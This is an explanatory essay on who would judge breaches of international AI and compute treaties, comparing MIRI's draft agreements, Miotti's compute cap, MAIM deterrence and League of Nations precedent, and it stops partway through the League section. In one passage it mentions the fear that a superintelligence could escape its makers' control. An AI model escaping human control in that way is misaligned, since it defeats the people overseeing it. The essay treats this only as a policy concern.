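# Who decides whether a party has broken an international AI or compute agreement

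## What it means to determine compliance with an AI agreement

An international AI or compute agreement is a treaty in which states accept limits on how anyone under their authority trains artificial intelligence, or on the advanced chips that such training needs. Researchers have drafted several, but no states have concluded one. Under any such treaty, someone has to determine compliance, which means deciding whether a party has kept its obligations. The parties may not agree on who that should be, a problem familiar to arms control negotiators. A determination is unilateral when one party makes it for itself about another, and centralised when a common body makes it on behalf of them all. A common body is any council, board, conference, court or panel that the parties set up to act for them. The choice between the two matters because a determination turns a suspicion into a legal ground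 for action.

### What an agreement would limit

A training run is a computation that sets or changes the parameters of an AI model, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Engineers measure its size by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Many proposals use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run or may not carry it out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and note that drafters can also write the threshold as a processing speed, in FLOP per second.

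One version limits total FLOP, which measures what somebody did with a set of chips over weeks, while the other limits speed, which is a property of the equipment itself. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second. A hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at full rate performs about 8.6 × 10²³ operations a day and passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the twelfth day. (The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.) Developers never get the full rate out of their chips, and at 40 per cent of it the run takes about 29 days. A visitor can tell whether the hall exceeds a speed limit by counting the chips, but would also need to know what the chips were doing during that month to tell whether the owner exceeded a limit on total FLOP.

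Most of the eight proposals add rules about chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables list registers of chip locations, caps on production, export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, advance approval of large runs, and requirements to gather chips in monitored facilities. A party could therefore break an agreement by carrying out a forbidden run at a site that inspectors already watch, diverting new chips before they reach such a site, or failing to declare chips it owned when the agreement began.

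*Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) distinguishes a treaty's primary obligations, such as the ban on using chemical weapons, from secondary ones, such as the duty to hand over certain information by a certain date. In an AI agreement, the secondary obligations would include declaring chips and sites. A missing declaration might be a minor clerical mistake or the only outward sign of a hidden cluster, so a great deal depends on who interprets it.

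The proposals aim at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and a rival's breach could expose even a compliant state to them. Governments also care about their position relative to rivals. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government with that outlook could not ignore a competitor's secret training run even if the resulting model was harmless. Timing matters too, because a finished run produces a file that its owner can copy and hide. A determination that comes six months late can still justify a penalty, but it is unlikely to recover the model.

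### From evidence to response

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them and settle disputes, and the technical mechanisms used to check on the parties. They analyze only the technical mechanisms, but the question of who determines compliance falls under the institutions. It helps to divide the institutions' work into four steps: collecting evidence, establishing facts, determining compliance, and responding.

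Suppose state B has declared no large computing site in one of its provinces, and state A notices a windowless building there with enough cooling equipment for about 10,000 chips. B is the accused party, the one whose compliance is in question. States can carry out each step of determining compliance individually or jointly.

| Step | What it settles | National version | Common version |
|---|---|---|---|
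| Collecting evidence | What there is to see | A uses national technical means: its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing | Inspectors who work for the common body make a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that a party suspects |
| Establishing facts | What happened at the site | A's intelligence analysts conclude that the chips ran a single job for a month | The technical secretariat, the common body's expert staff, reaches a conclusion and reports it |
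| Determining compliance | Whether B broke the agreement | A's government declares B in breach | The council votes that B is in breach |
| Responding | What happens to B | A suspends its own obligations | The council requires all parties to stop supplying B with chips |

The first two steps make up verification, the collection and analysis of evidence about whether parties keep an agreement. Establishing facts is a separate task from determining compliance, though the two are easy to confuse when a fact is bad enough to seem like proof of a violation. Everyone might accept that 10,000 chips in a building ran for a month and still disagree about whether two linked jobs, each just below the compute threshold, count as one training run. That question is about what the agreement's text means, and a chip engineer has no special authority to answer it. Investigators sometimes deliberately limit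 themselves to establishing facts. In 2013 a United Nations mission confirmed four chemical attacks in Syria, including the one at Ghouta, but did not attribute responsibility for them. *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, a chapter of an online course on non-proliferation, describes this case and the general pattern, in which technical staff supply findings and states, individually or together, make the political decision that someone has broken the rules.

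"Unilateral" and "centralised" are the ends of a range. Two options at each of four steps give sixteen arrangements, and a treaty can also mix options within a step, for instance by letting inspectors use satellite pictures that a party gives them. A party could rely on common inspectors for its facts but make the determination itself. Or the parties could leave the evidence to national intelligence services, give the determination to a council, and let each government choose its response.

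Common determinations also differ in force. A binding determination legally obliges all parties, including those that disagree with it, whereas parties are free to ignore a recommendation. UN General Assembly resolutions on weapons matters are recommendations, but the Security Council can make binding decisions. Any one of the Council's five permanent members can block a decision with a veto, so a formally centralised system may produce no determination against a permanent member or its friends.

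### The default rule

Within a country, courts decide who broke a contract, and the loser has to accept the decision. Dunworth points out that no supreme body has that authority between states, and governments are free to create a separate mechanism for each treaty. If they create none, each state decides for itself what the treaty requires and whether the others have complied. Arbitrators in a 1978 air services dispute between the United States and France stated that this is the ordinary rule of international law unless the states involved have agreed otherwise.

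The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs when a state may suspend or end a treaty because another party breached it. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without ratification. Article 60 requires a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Exceeding a cap would be a material breach of an agreement whose whole purpose is that cap. Submitting a form late probably would not be, unless the delay concealed a larger violation.

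If the treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to invoke it as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty, in whole or in part. With more parties the rules branch:

- All the others, if they are unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the defaulting state or altogether.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
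- Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach radically changes the position of everyone.

The jurists who prepared the Convention had disarmament in mind when they wrote the last of these rules. A cap on training runs looks like the same kind of treaty, because restraint by most developers is worth little if one large developer ignores it. A single violation, or a sincere but mistaken belief in one, could therefore give every other party an argument to stop observing the cap. Article 65 slows this process somewhat by requiring a state that wants to suspend to notify the other parties in writing and normally wait at least three months for objections, though the state may act sooner in cases of special urgency.

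Countermeasures are a separate remedy. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to push the wrongdoer back into compliance, such as withholding something owed under a different treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for codifying international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first call on the other to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it is taking urgent steps to preserve its rights. It may not use force, its measures must be proportionate to the injury, and as far as possible it should choose measures it can later reverse.

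All of this depends on the injured state's own reading of events. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken assessment may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. Hungary and Czechoslovakia each wrongly claimed to be within its rights in a dispute over a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work in 1989 and declared the treaty at an end in May 1992, partly on the ground that Czechoslovakia was in material breach. That October, Czechoslovakia diverted the river into a scheme of its own. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had no right to stop work and had ended the treaty before any breach that could justify doing so. It also held that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore not a lawful countermeasure, and that both Hungary and Slovakia, which had by then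 taken Czechoslovakia's place, owed compensation.

The Court could rule only because both governments had agreed to bring the case. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general compulsory jurisdiction, and Dunworth finds that states have made relatively few attempts to take weapons disputes there. A state that wrongly accused a rival of breaking an AI agreement would be legally liable, but quite possibly no court would have jurisdiction to rule on it.

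A mistaken response to a suspected breach can also be harder to correct in AI than in trade. A government can refund a tariff it imposed in error, but if it suspended the cap in error and used those months to train a model far above the threshold, it would already have done what the treaty was meant to prevent.

### The case for each arrangement

Governments that want to judge compliance for themselves argue first from autonomy. Few great powers would let a majority of other states decide whether a rival threatens them, and even fewer would let that majority rule on their own data centres. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

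A more practical argument for letting each government judge compliance itself is the need for secrecy. The best evidence of a hidden training run might come from an intercepted message or an informant inside the laboratory. To persuade a council, the accuser would have to show this evidence to members who may include the accused party or its allies, whereas a government that judges alone can act on evidence it cannot reveal.

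A decision on compliance may also come after the run in question has finished. In the example above, a run at 10,000 H100-equivalents took between twelve days and a month. The ordinary notice period in Article 65 is three months, and a council that waits for an inspection report and then debates it may be no quicker.

Supporters of a common body can reply that the accuser is an interested party. Under an AI cap that interest is unusually direct, because a finding that the accused state cheated would free the accuser to resume training. Most members of a common body would not have that temptation. The body can also apply the rules consistently, whereas five governments that each decide what counts as one training run may well arrive at five definitions and apply the more generous ones to their friends.

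Other states' acceptance of a determination matters most when the response requires their help. A could not cut off B's chip supply alone if other states make or resell chips, and those states are more likely to join in after a decision they had a part in. How much acceptance matters depends partly on why states keep treaties. Dunworth describes two schools. On the rational-actor view, states comply when it directly serves their interest, so a determination matters only as much as the sanctions behind it. The normative view gives more weight to reputation and to a long-term stake in a working system. On that view, who makes the determination matters a good deal, because an accusation from a rival is easy to dismiss as rivalry.

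A common body may not be impartial, though. Its members are usually governments, which vote with their alliances in mind, and *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* acknowledges that vetoes and geopolitical conflict have often hampered the Security Council. Much of the disagreement depends on what evidence is available. If inspectors can enter the building, A has far less need to rely on its secret sources, and the secrecy argument weakens. Without that access, the council has to choose between trusting A and doing nothing.

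### Where the US–China talks stand

No international agreement in force limits training compute. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk and to warn each other.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the exchange on AI as the first of its kind, held within the regular trade consultations. Within days, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation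 On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which match closely except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", wording also reflected in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Neither text limits anything. The dialogue exists to exchange views, and a government could hardly commit a material breach of that. The channel is for incidents, which the announcements did not define. An investor in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow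 an alert. Bessent suggested that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a warning might supply evidence, and perhaps an early explanation that prevents a false accusation, but the receiving government would still establish the facts and draw the conclusions by itself.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. None of the accounts of the meeting describes the alert channel in operation.

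The meeting produced one understanding that a party could conceivably break. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports a broader statement from Xi that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. If one government suspected the other of a breach, it would have to rely on its own intelligence and its own interpretation of an unwritten understanding.

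The two presidents were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, a date given in The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026). In an article The Straits Times carried before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now, the only rules on who would judge a breach of a compute limit are in researchers' drafts.

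## What AI proposals say about who judges

The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* ("the book treaty") accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's governance team published a version built around the United States and China, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; "the US–China draft"). The two share much of their wording but differ sharply on who decides whether a party has cheated. The book treaty's drafters admit that they are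 not well versed in international law and offer their text as an illustration, so some of its gaps may be oversights.

### The limits, and a presumption about motive

Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get approval, while smaller runs need no permission. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. A data centre with 10,000 of them would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 28 hours at full speed, or in about three days at 40 per cent.

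According to the drafts, numerical caps prevent disputes over how to read a qualitative phrase. But both drafts also restrict research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and a count of operations can't define that research. A division of the common body's technical staff, in which every party has a representative, interprets the research categories and decides which activities to ban.

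Article II of both drafts requires the parties to assume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to show how big a training run was, but not what anyone meant to do with the model. The assumption matters because another article permits the use of force against projects that aim to create superintelligence.

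### Two kinds of council

The book treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The US–China draft has an executive council and a Coalition Technical Body, which does the work of a secretariat.

| Clause | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two-year terms | The United States and China, with room for others later |
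| Determining a violation | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency decides, and 30 days of silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Evidence about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it determines that a run violates the treaty | The technical body passes everything to the United States and China |
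| Emergency changes to the limits | The Director-General can make them for 30 days, after which they need a council majority | The same, but they then need the consent of every council member |

No member of the 15-seat council has a veto, not even the five permanent members of the Security Council. The book treaty does not specify whether a majority means eight of the fifteen members or more than half of those voting. It sets the quorum at two-thirds, or ten members, so six members could prevent a vote by staying away.

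The book treaty also has an unusual rule for declared training runs. If the agency determines that one violates the treaty, it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves whether it did. This is a compromise between the unilateral and centralised arrangements, because the agency's experts judge first and each government can then check their work. However, the rule covers only runs that developers have declared.

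Under the US–China draft, both governments see the evidence from the start. Each uses its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body must give both everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Inspectors from both governments must also review and sign off on each monitored run before it begins. This makes some violations much easier to establish, because a run without both signatures is a breach whatever its purpose.

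Scher and colleagues wanted the council to reflect who has power over AI, and they say a small council can change the rules faster. They centralise only the functions they believe must be central, such as maintaining the limits, so that each government gives up as little autonomy as possible. They also expect the United States and China to insist on doing their own analysis, whatever a treaty provides. If states merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, each of the two would assume the other was hiding some.

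Countries other than the United States and China would have no vote on whether they had broken the agreement. If those two both concluded that a French laboratory had exceeded the limit, their council could find France in violation. The council may invite parties of its choice to join its debates and see sensitive information. The draft is therefore highly centralised for every party except the two that run it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their interests, and they leave the council's membership open to negotiation.

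### How a complaint would proceed

Article XI, on disputes, is nearly identical in the two drafts. If state A is suspicious of the windowless building in state B, it notifies B of its concern and informs the Director-General and the council. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify. If that does not settle the matter, A may ask the council to help adjudicate, and may request a challenge inspection.

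If the council approves the inspection, B must open the building within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. B still has some influence over the inspection, because both A and B must approve the inspectors. The technical staff choose them from lists prepared with the parties. Each party must accept up to 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the number. The council can also ask the technical staff to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend ways to resolve the dispute.

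If the council then determines that B violated the agreement, it has four listed remedies:

- require more monitoring of B's AI activities, or tighter restrictions on them
- require B to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend that parties take "protective actions", which can include force.

The first two are orders and the last two are recommendations, so the council's decisions would be only partly binding. Neither draft specifies whether a party that disagrees with the determination must still accept it as correct.

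The drafters borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. According to If Anyone Builds It's notes on the article, they cut this to five because digital developments spread so quickly, and even five may be too many. The notes also suggest that the council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as its counterpart for chemical weapons can. All the deadlines apply to the accused party, and the council has none for approving an inspection or deciding whether there was a violation.

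### When the accused party has a vote

Neither draft requires the accused party to abstain. This hardly matters in the 15-member council. If all the other members vote, A needs eight votes whether B votes against the finding or abstains, since a 7–7 tie fails. B's vote could change the result only if other members abstained or were absent.

Under the US–China draft, either country can block a finding that it broke the agreement, as well as any challenge inspection on its own territory. It can also veto decisions by the technical body. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions but does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that a ruling on a past violation does not need consensus. That would not help the accuser much, because it would have only one of the two votes, which is not a majority.

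The two-member council can therefore determine a violation by a third country, or by a member that admits one. When the United States and China accuse each other, the formal procedure would probably end without a determination, and each government would fall back on the conclusions of its own verification effort. This would be a unilateral determination, though a much better informed one than either government could make today. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement described the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. That could be true of a quarrel between Japan and Brazil. It cannot be true of one between the council's only two members. (The *Summary* also suggests that the council might never grow beyond them.)

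A rule that the accused must abstain would not solve this. If China were accused and had to abstain, the United States would be the only judge of its own accusation, and its finding would have the legal force of a council decision. Neither government is likely to agree to that. An abstention rule makes sense only if the council has other members who can decide the case without the accuser controlling the result. The book treaty has such members, but the great powers would have to accept that a majority of other states could order them to surrender their chips.

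### Acting on "credible evidence"

Article XII, also nearly the same in both drafts, allows a party to act before the council has determined anything. The party needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, whether or not a party to the agreement, is conducting or imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It may then take necessary and proportionate protective actions, which can include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters, and military attacks on AI hardware.

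The drafters mean such actions to be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party should first try other approaches. The article's examples are trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but not the dispute procedure. Article I commits the parties to that procedure as a way to minimise unnecessary protective actions, but no clause requires a party to obtain, or even request, a council determination before using force. Neither draft defines credible evidence or appoints anyone to assess it beforehand, so in practice the party that wants to act would assess its own case.

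Suppose A is convinced that B's building holds an illegal training run, and destroys its cooling plant. A must limit harm to civilians where practical and may not use the attack to seize territory or change B's government. As soon as security permits, A must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the common body certifies that the activity has ceased, when B has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when A itself determines that the threat is over.

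B has agreed in advance not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocation and not to retaliate, but B would decide for itself whether the attack was measured. If the chips were being used to forecast the weather, B's government would consider the attack unlawful, and nothing in the article would give it a reason to hold back. The two sides would each have made their own determination, and some of the hardware would already have been destroyed.

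The council reviews each protective action afterwards. Under the book treaty, a majority can find that A's attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, and apply the same remedies as for any other violation. Those remedies do not include compensation for B. Under the US–China draft, a finding against A needs consensus, so A can block it if A is the United States or China. The draft provides no other way to judge what A did.

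Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave all this unstated, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to spell it out because they think the threat of protective action is central to making the agreement work, and because writing it down lets them add safeguards against misuse. They hope that deadlines of hours and days are short enough that parties will wait for a ruling. They concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it considers necessary for its own security.

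The concession is hard to dispute as a prediction, but it does not show that a treaty should approve such actions in advance. A state that attacks without legal cover risks angering its allies and facing a claim for damages, which gives it some reason to check its evidence again. Article XII reduces those risks for mistaken attacks as well as justified ones. The drafters could answer that a vague threat deters nobody, and that a state considering an illegal run should know exactly what it risks. Which consideration matters more depends on how often governments would misread the evidence.

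In a post about states that stay outside the agreement, MIRI describes protective actions that escalate gradually from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. MIRI also says that other nations may abandon the agreement and join the race if they learn of a dash for superintelligence, have their own chips, and are not certain that they can stop the dash. An accusation that nobody can resolve might have the same effect even if it were false.

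The US–China draft's notes mention a less violent option in connection with states that withdraw. The two governments could install kill switches in their chip clusters so that either could permanently shut down the other's. This would still let one government act on its own judgment, and faster than by any other means.

### The appeal to self-defence

Countermeasures may not involve force, so the drafts need another legal basis for attacks on data centres. Article XII cites the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

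The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two accepted exceptions: authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest forms of force and held that supplying rebels with weapons did not qualify. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Court added that Article 51 does not permit force beyond its strict terms to protect perceived security interests, and that a worried state could go to the Security Council instead.

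Many governments, including successive British ones, nevertheless hold that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from the *Caroline* affair, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In 1841, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers now read imminence more broadly, considering how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether the victim will have another chance to prevent it.

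The last of these gives the drafters their best argument. If a finished superintelligence could not be stopped, the final days of its training might be the last chance to prevent it. But Article XII can apply long before that point. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect current algorithms to produce dangerous AI. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and give DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, as an example. Proof that B exceeded the limit would show that B broke the agreement, but not that an attack was days away. Article II's presumption about B's motive has no counterpart in the Charter.

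Self-defence also requires an attack, whereas the drafters mainly fear a catastrophic accident in which a superintelligence escapes its makers' control and the state that trained it is a victim too. International law lets a state facing "grave and imminent peril" plead necessity, but that plea cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among them.

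Past cases only partly support the drafters. In June 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad and claimed self-defence against a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. Scher and colleagues cite later events, among them the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, which show that states do act this way but do not show that doing so is lawful. The codified precedent they cite is Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows the Security Council to take military measures and is therefore a precedent for action by a common body.

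Consent might be a better legal basis for protective actions. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, and the parties to Article XII agree in advance not to treat a qualifying protective action as aggression. This could justify some measures between parties, such as a cyber operation or the use of an agreed kill switch. It cannot justify attacking a country that never joined, although Article XII covers non-parties too. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations also prevail over its other treaties, so even a party's advance consent to bombing would be open to challenge.

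Something similar happened in Cyprus. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to protect the newly independent country's constitutional order. Each reserved the right to act alone to restore it if they could not act together. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Cyprus has always denied that the clause allowed military force, and Turkish troops are still on the island.

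Most of these objections concern the use of force. A party that responds with export controls or visa bans seldom needs Article 51. Article XII also has a smaller defect that would be easy to fix. It requires only a public statement, whereas Article 51 requires a state to report self-defence measures to the Security Council immediately.

### A compute cap that leaves the judge for later

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), barely addresses who would decide whether a party had broken the treaty. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. States would declare large concentrations of advanced chips to the relevant international authorities and negotiate in good faith over a protocol for independent investigators. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, mainly to verify compliance and enforce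 the treaty.

Until that agency exists, nobody has the job of deciding whether a party has complied. States must report to the UN Security Council any individuals or groups they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI, and must investigate credible threats. A separate clause requires them to report suspected violations of the treaty but does not specify to whom. The treaty provides for a hotline between leaders and a conference at least once a year, but the conference has no power to rule on an accusation. If parties disagree about what the treaty means or how it applies, they consult and settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

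The Security Council could still act under its own powers if it saw a threat to international peace and no permanent member used its veto. Otherwise the default rule applies. Miotti's draft would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so the first two parties might be under that rule for years before an agency existed. The draft has an advantage over the MIRI drafts in that its clause on disputes mentions only peaceful means. It does not authorise anyone to bomb a data centre, so a state that did so would need a justification from outside the treaty.

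### Rivals who judge and sabotage each other

At the unilateral end of the range, no treaty is needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named to echo the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could overwhelm it, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. Each state collects its own evidence, decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and chooses its own response. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes MAIM as a forecast that countries will use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop one another.

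MAIM is also a proposal for making such conflict less dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says states should agree on escalation ladders, so that a small act of sabotage serves as a warning before a large one. It also says they should discuss where the lines are, avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals see a serious escalation, and introduce transparency and verification. The simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

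*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes "intelligence recursion" as its main red line, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. This is harder to judge from outside than a limit on the number of computing operations. Satellites can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether people or AI models are making the decisions about the next model. To find that out, a rival would need an inspector or a source inside the laboratory.

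Hendrycks and Khoja summarise and answer several critics of the plan. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one being coercive. They do not deny that the threat is unilateral. Their reply assumes that a bid for dominance has been correctly identified, and under MAIM the rival makes that judgement. They also grant that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. If norms do change, the legal objections to Article XII may also weaken, but they have not done so yet.

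Rehman's group also warns that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, argues that rivals cannot see each other's progress well and that sudden advances could catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a world without MAIM would still have spies and frightened governments. But states can see less under some arrangements than others. Inspectors with access to the building would help them see more, and MAIM's more stable forms also depend on such inspectors.

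David Abecassis, who co-wrote the US–China draft, doubts that lines would work if a recursion took only days or weeks, because rivals would not have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja point to projections of months or years, and add that transparency could help states set earlier lines with wider safety margins. They also defend some vagueness, noting that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before the United States retaliated. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a rival might cross a line about research methods without outsiders knowing, or stay behind it and be attacked anyway.

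Researchers also disagree about whether the threat would deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue. Abecassis makes a similar point. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would at least have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees a benefit in this mutual slowdown but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a ballistic attack, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. A state would then have to choose between living with its suspicions and starting a war over them.

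MAIM and Article XII involve much the same physical acts, but the MIRI drafts add a shared limit, a public statement by the state that acts, and a review. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence under MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of failure is enough to discourage a project. But if nobody knows who acted, no council can assess whether the evidence was credible, and the victim has to guess whom to blame.

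## How League of Nations members judged breaches for themselves

Under MAIM, each government would judge its rivals without an agreed rule. The victors of the First World War set up the League of Nations in 1920 to prevent another such war. Its members had agreed on a rule and a penalty, but each still judged breaches for itself. In 1935, about fifty of them concluded within a week or so that Italy had broken the rule by invading Ethiopia. Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway, so the case helps to separate deciding that a party has cheated from doing something about it.

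### A penalty without a judge

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, restricted war without banning it. Members had to take any serious dispute to arbitrators or to the League's Council, and could not go to war until three months after the arbitrators ruled or the Council reported. The Council had a few permanent members, all great powers, and several others chosen by the Assembly, in which every member had a seat. If everyone on the Council except the parties to the dispute endorsed a report, no member could go to war with a party that complied with it. Otherwise, members could take whatever action they considered necessary.

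Article 16 treated a member that went to war in breach of these rules as having committed an act of war against all the others. The other members promised to cut off trade and finance with the offender immediately, and to stop non-members from dealing with it too. The Council would recommend what armed forces each government should contribute.

The League Covenant's drafters did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred. They wrote that the consequences would follow *ipso facto*, "by that very fact", as though any breach would be plain to everyone. Taylor (1925), in *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, lists the questions this left open, including "Who is to judge when a State may rightfully apply pressure against a neighbor?"

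Whether a breach had occurred mattered most to small countries next to large ones, because a member that joined an embargo against a powerful neighbour might lose its main market. Sweden warned that a great power might even occupy a smaller one to protect economic interests threatened by a blockade. The Scandinavian governments wanted the Council to be able to let such members keep trading with the offender. The United States had stayed out of the League, so American firms could sell an offender whatever League members withheld.

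### The argument of 1921

In 1921 the Council appointed an International Blockade Commission to study how Article 16 would work, and the Assembly debated the results that autumn. The League's Secretary-General had already written in a memorandum that the primary responsibility lay with each government separately.

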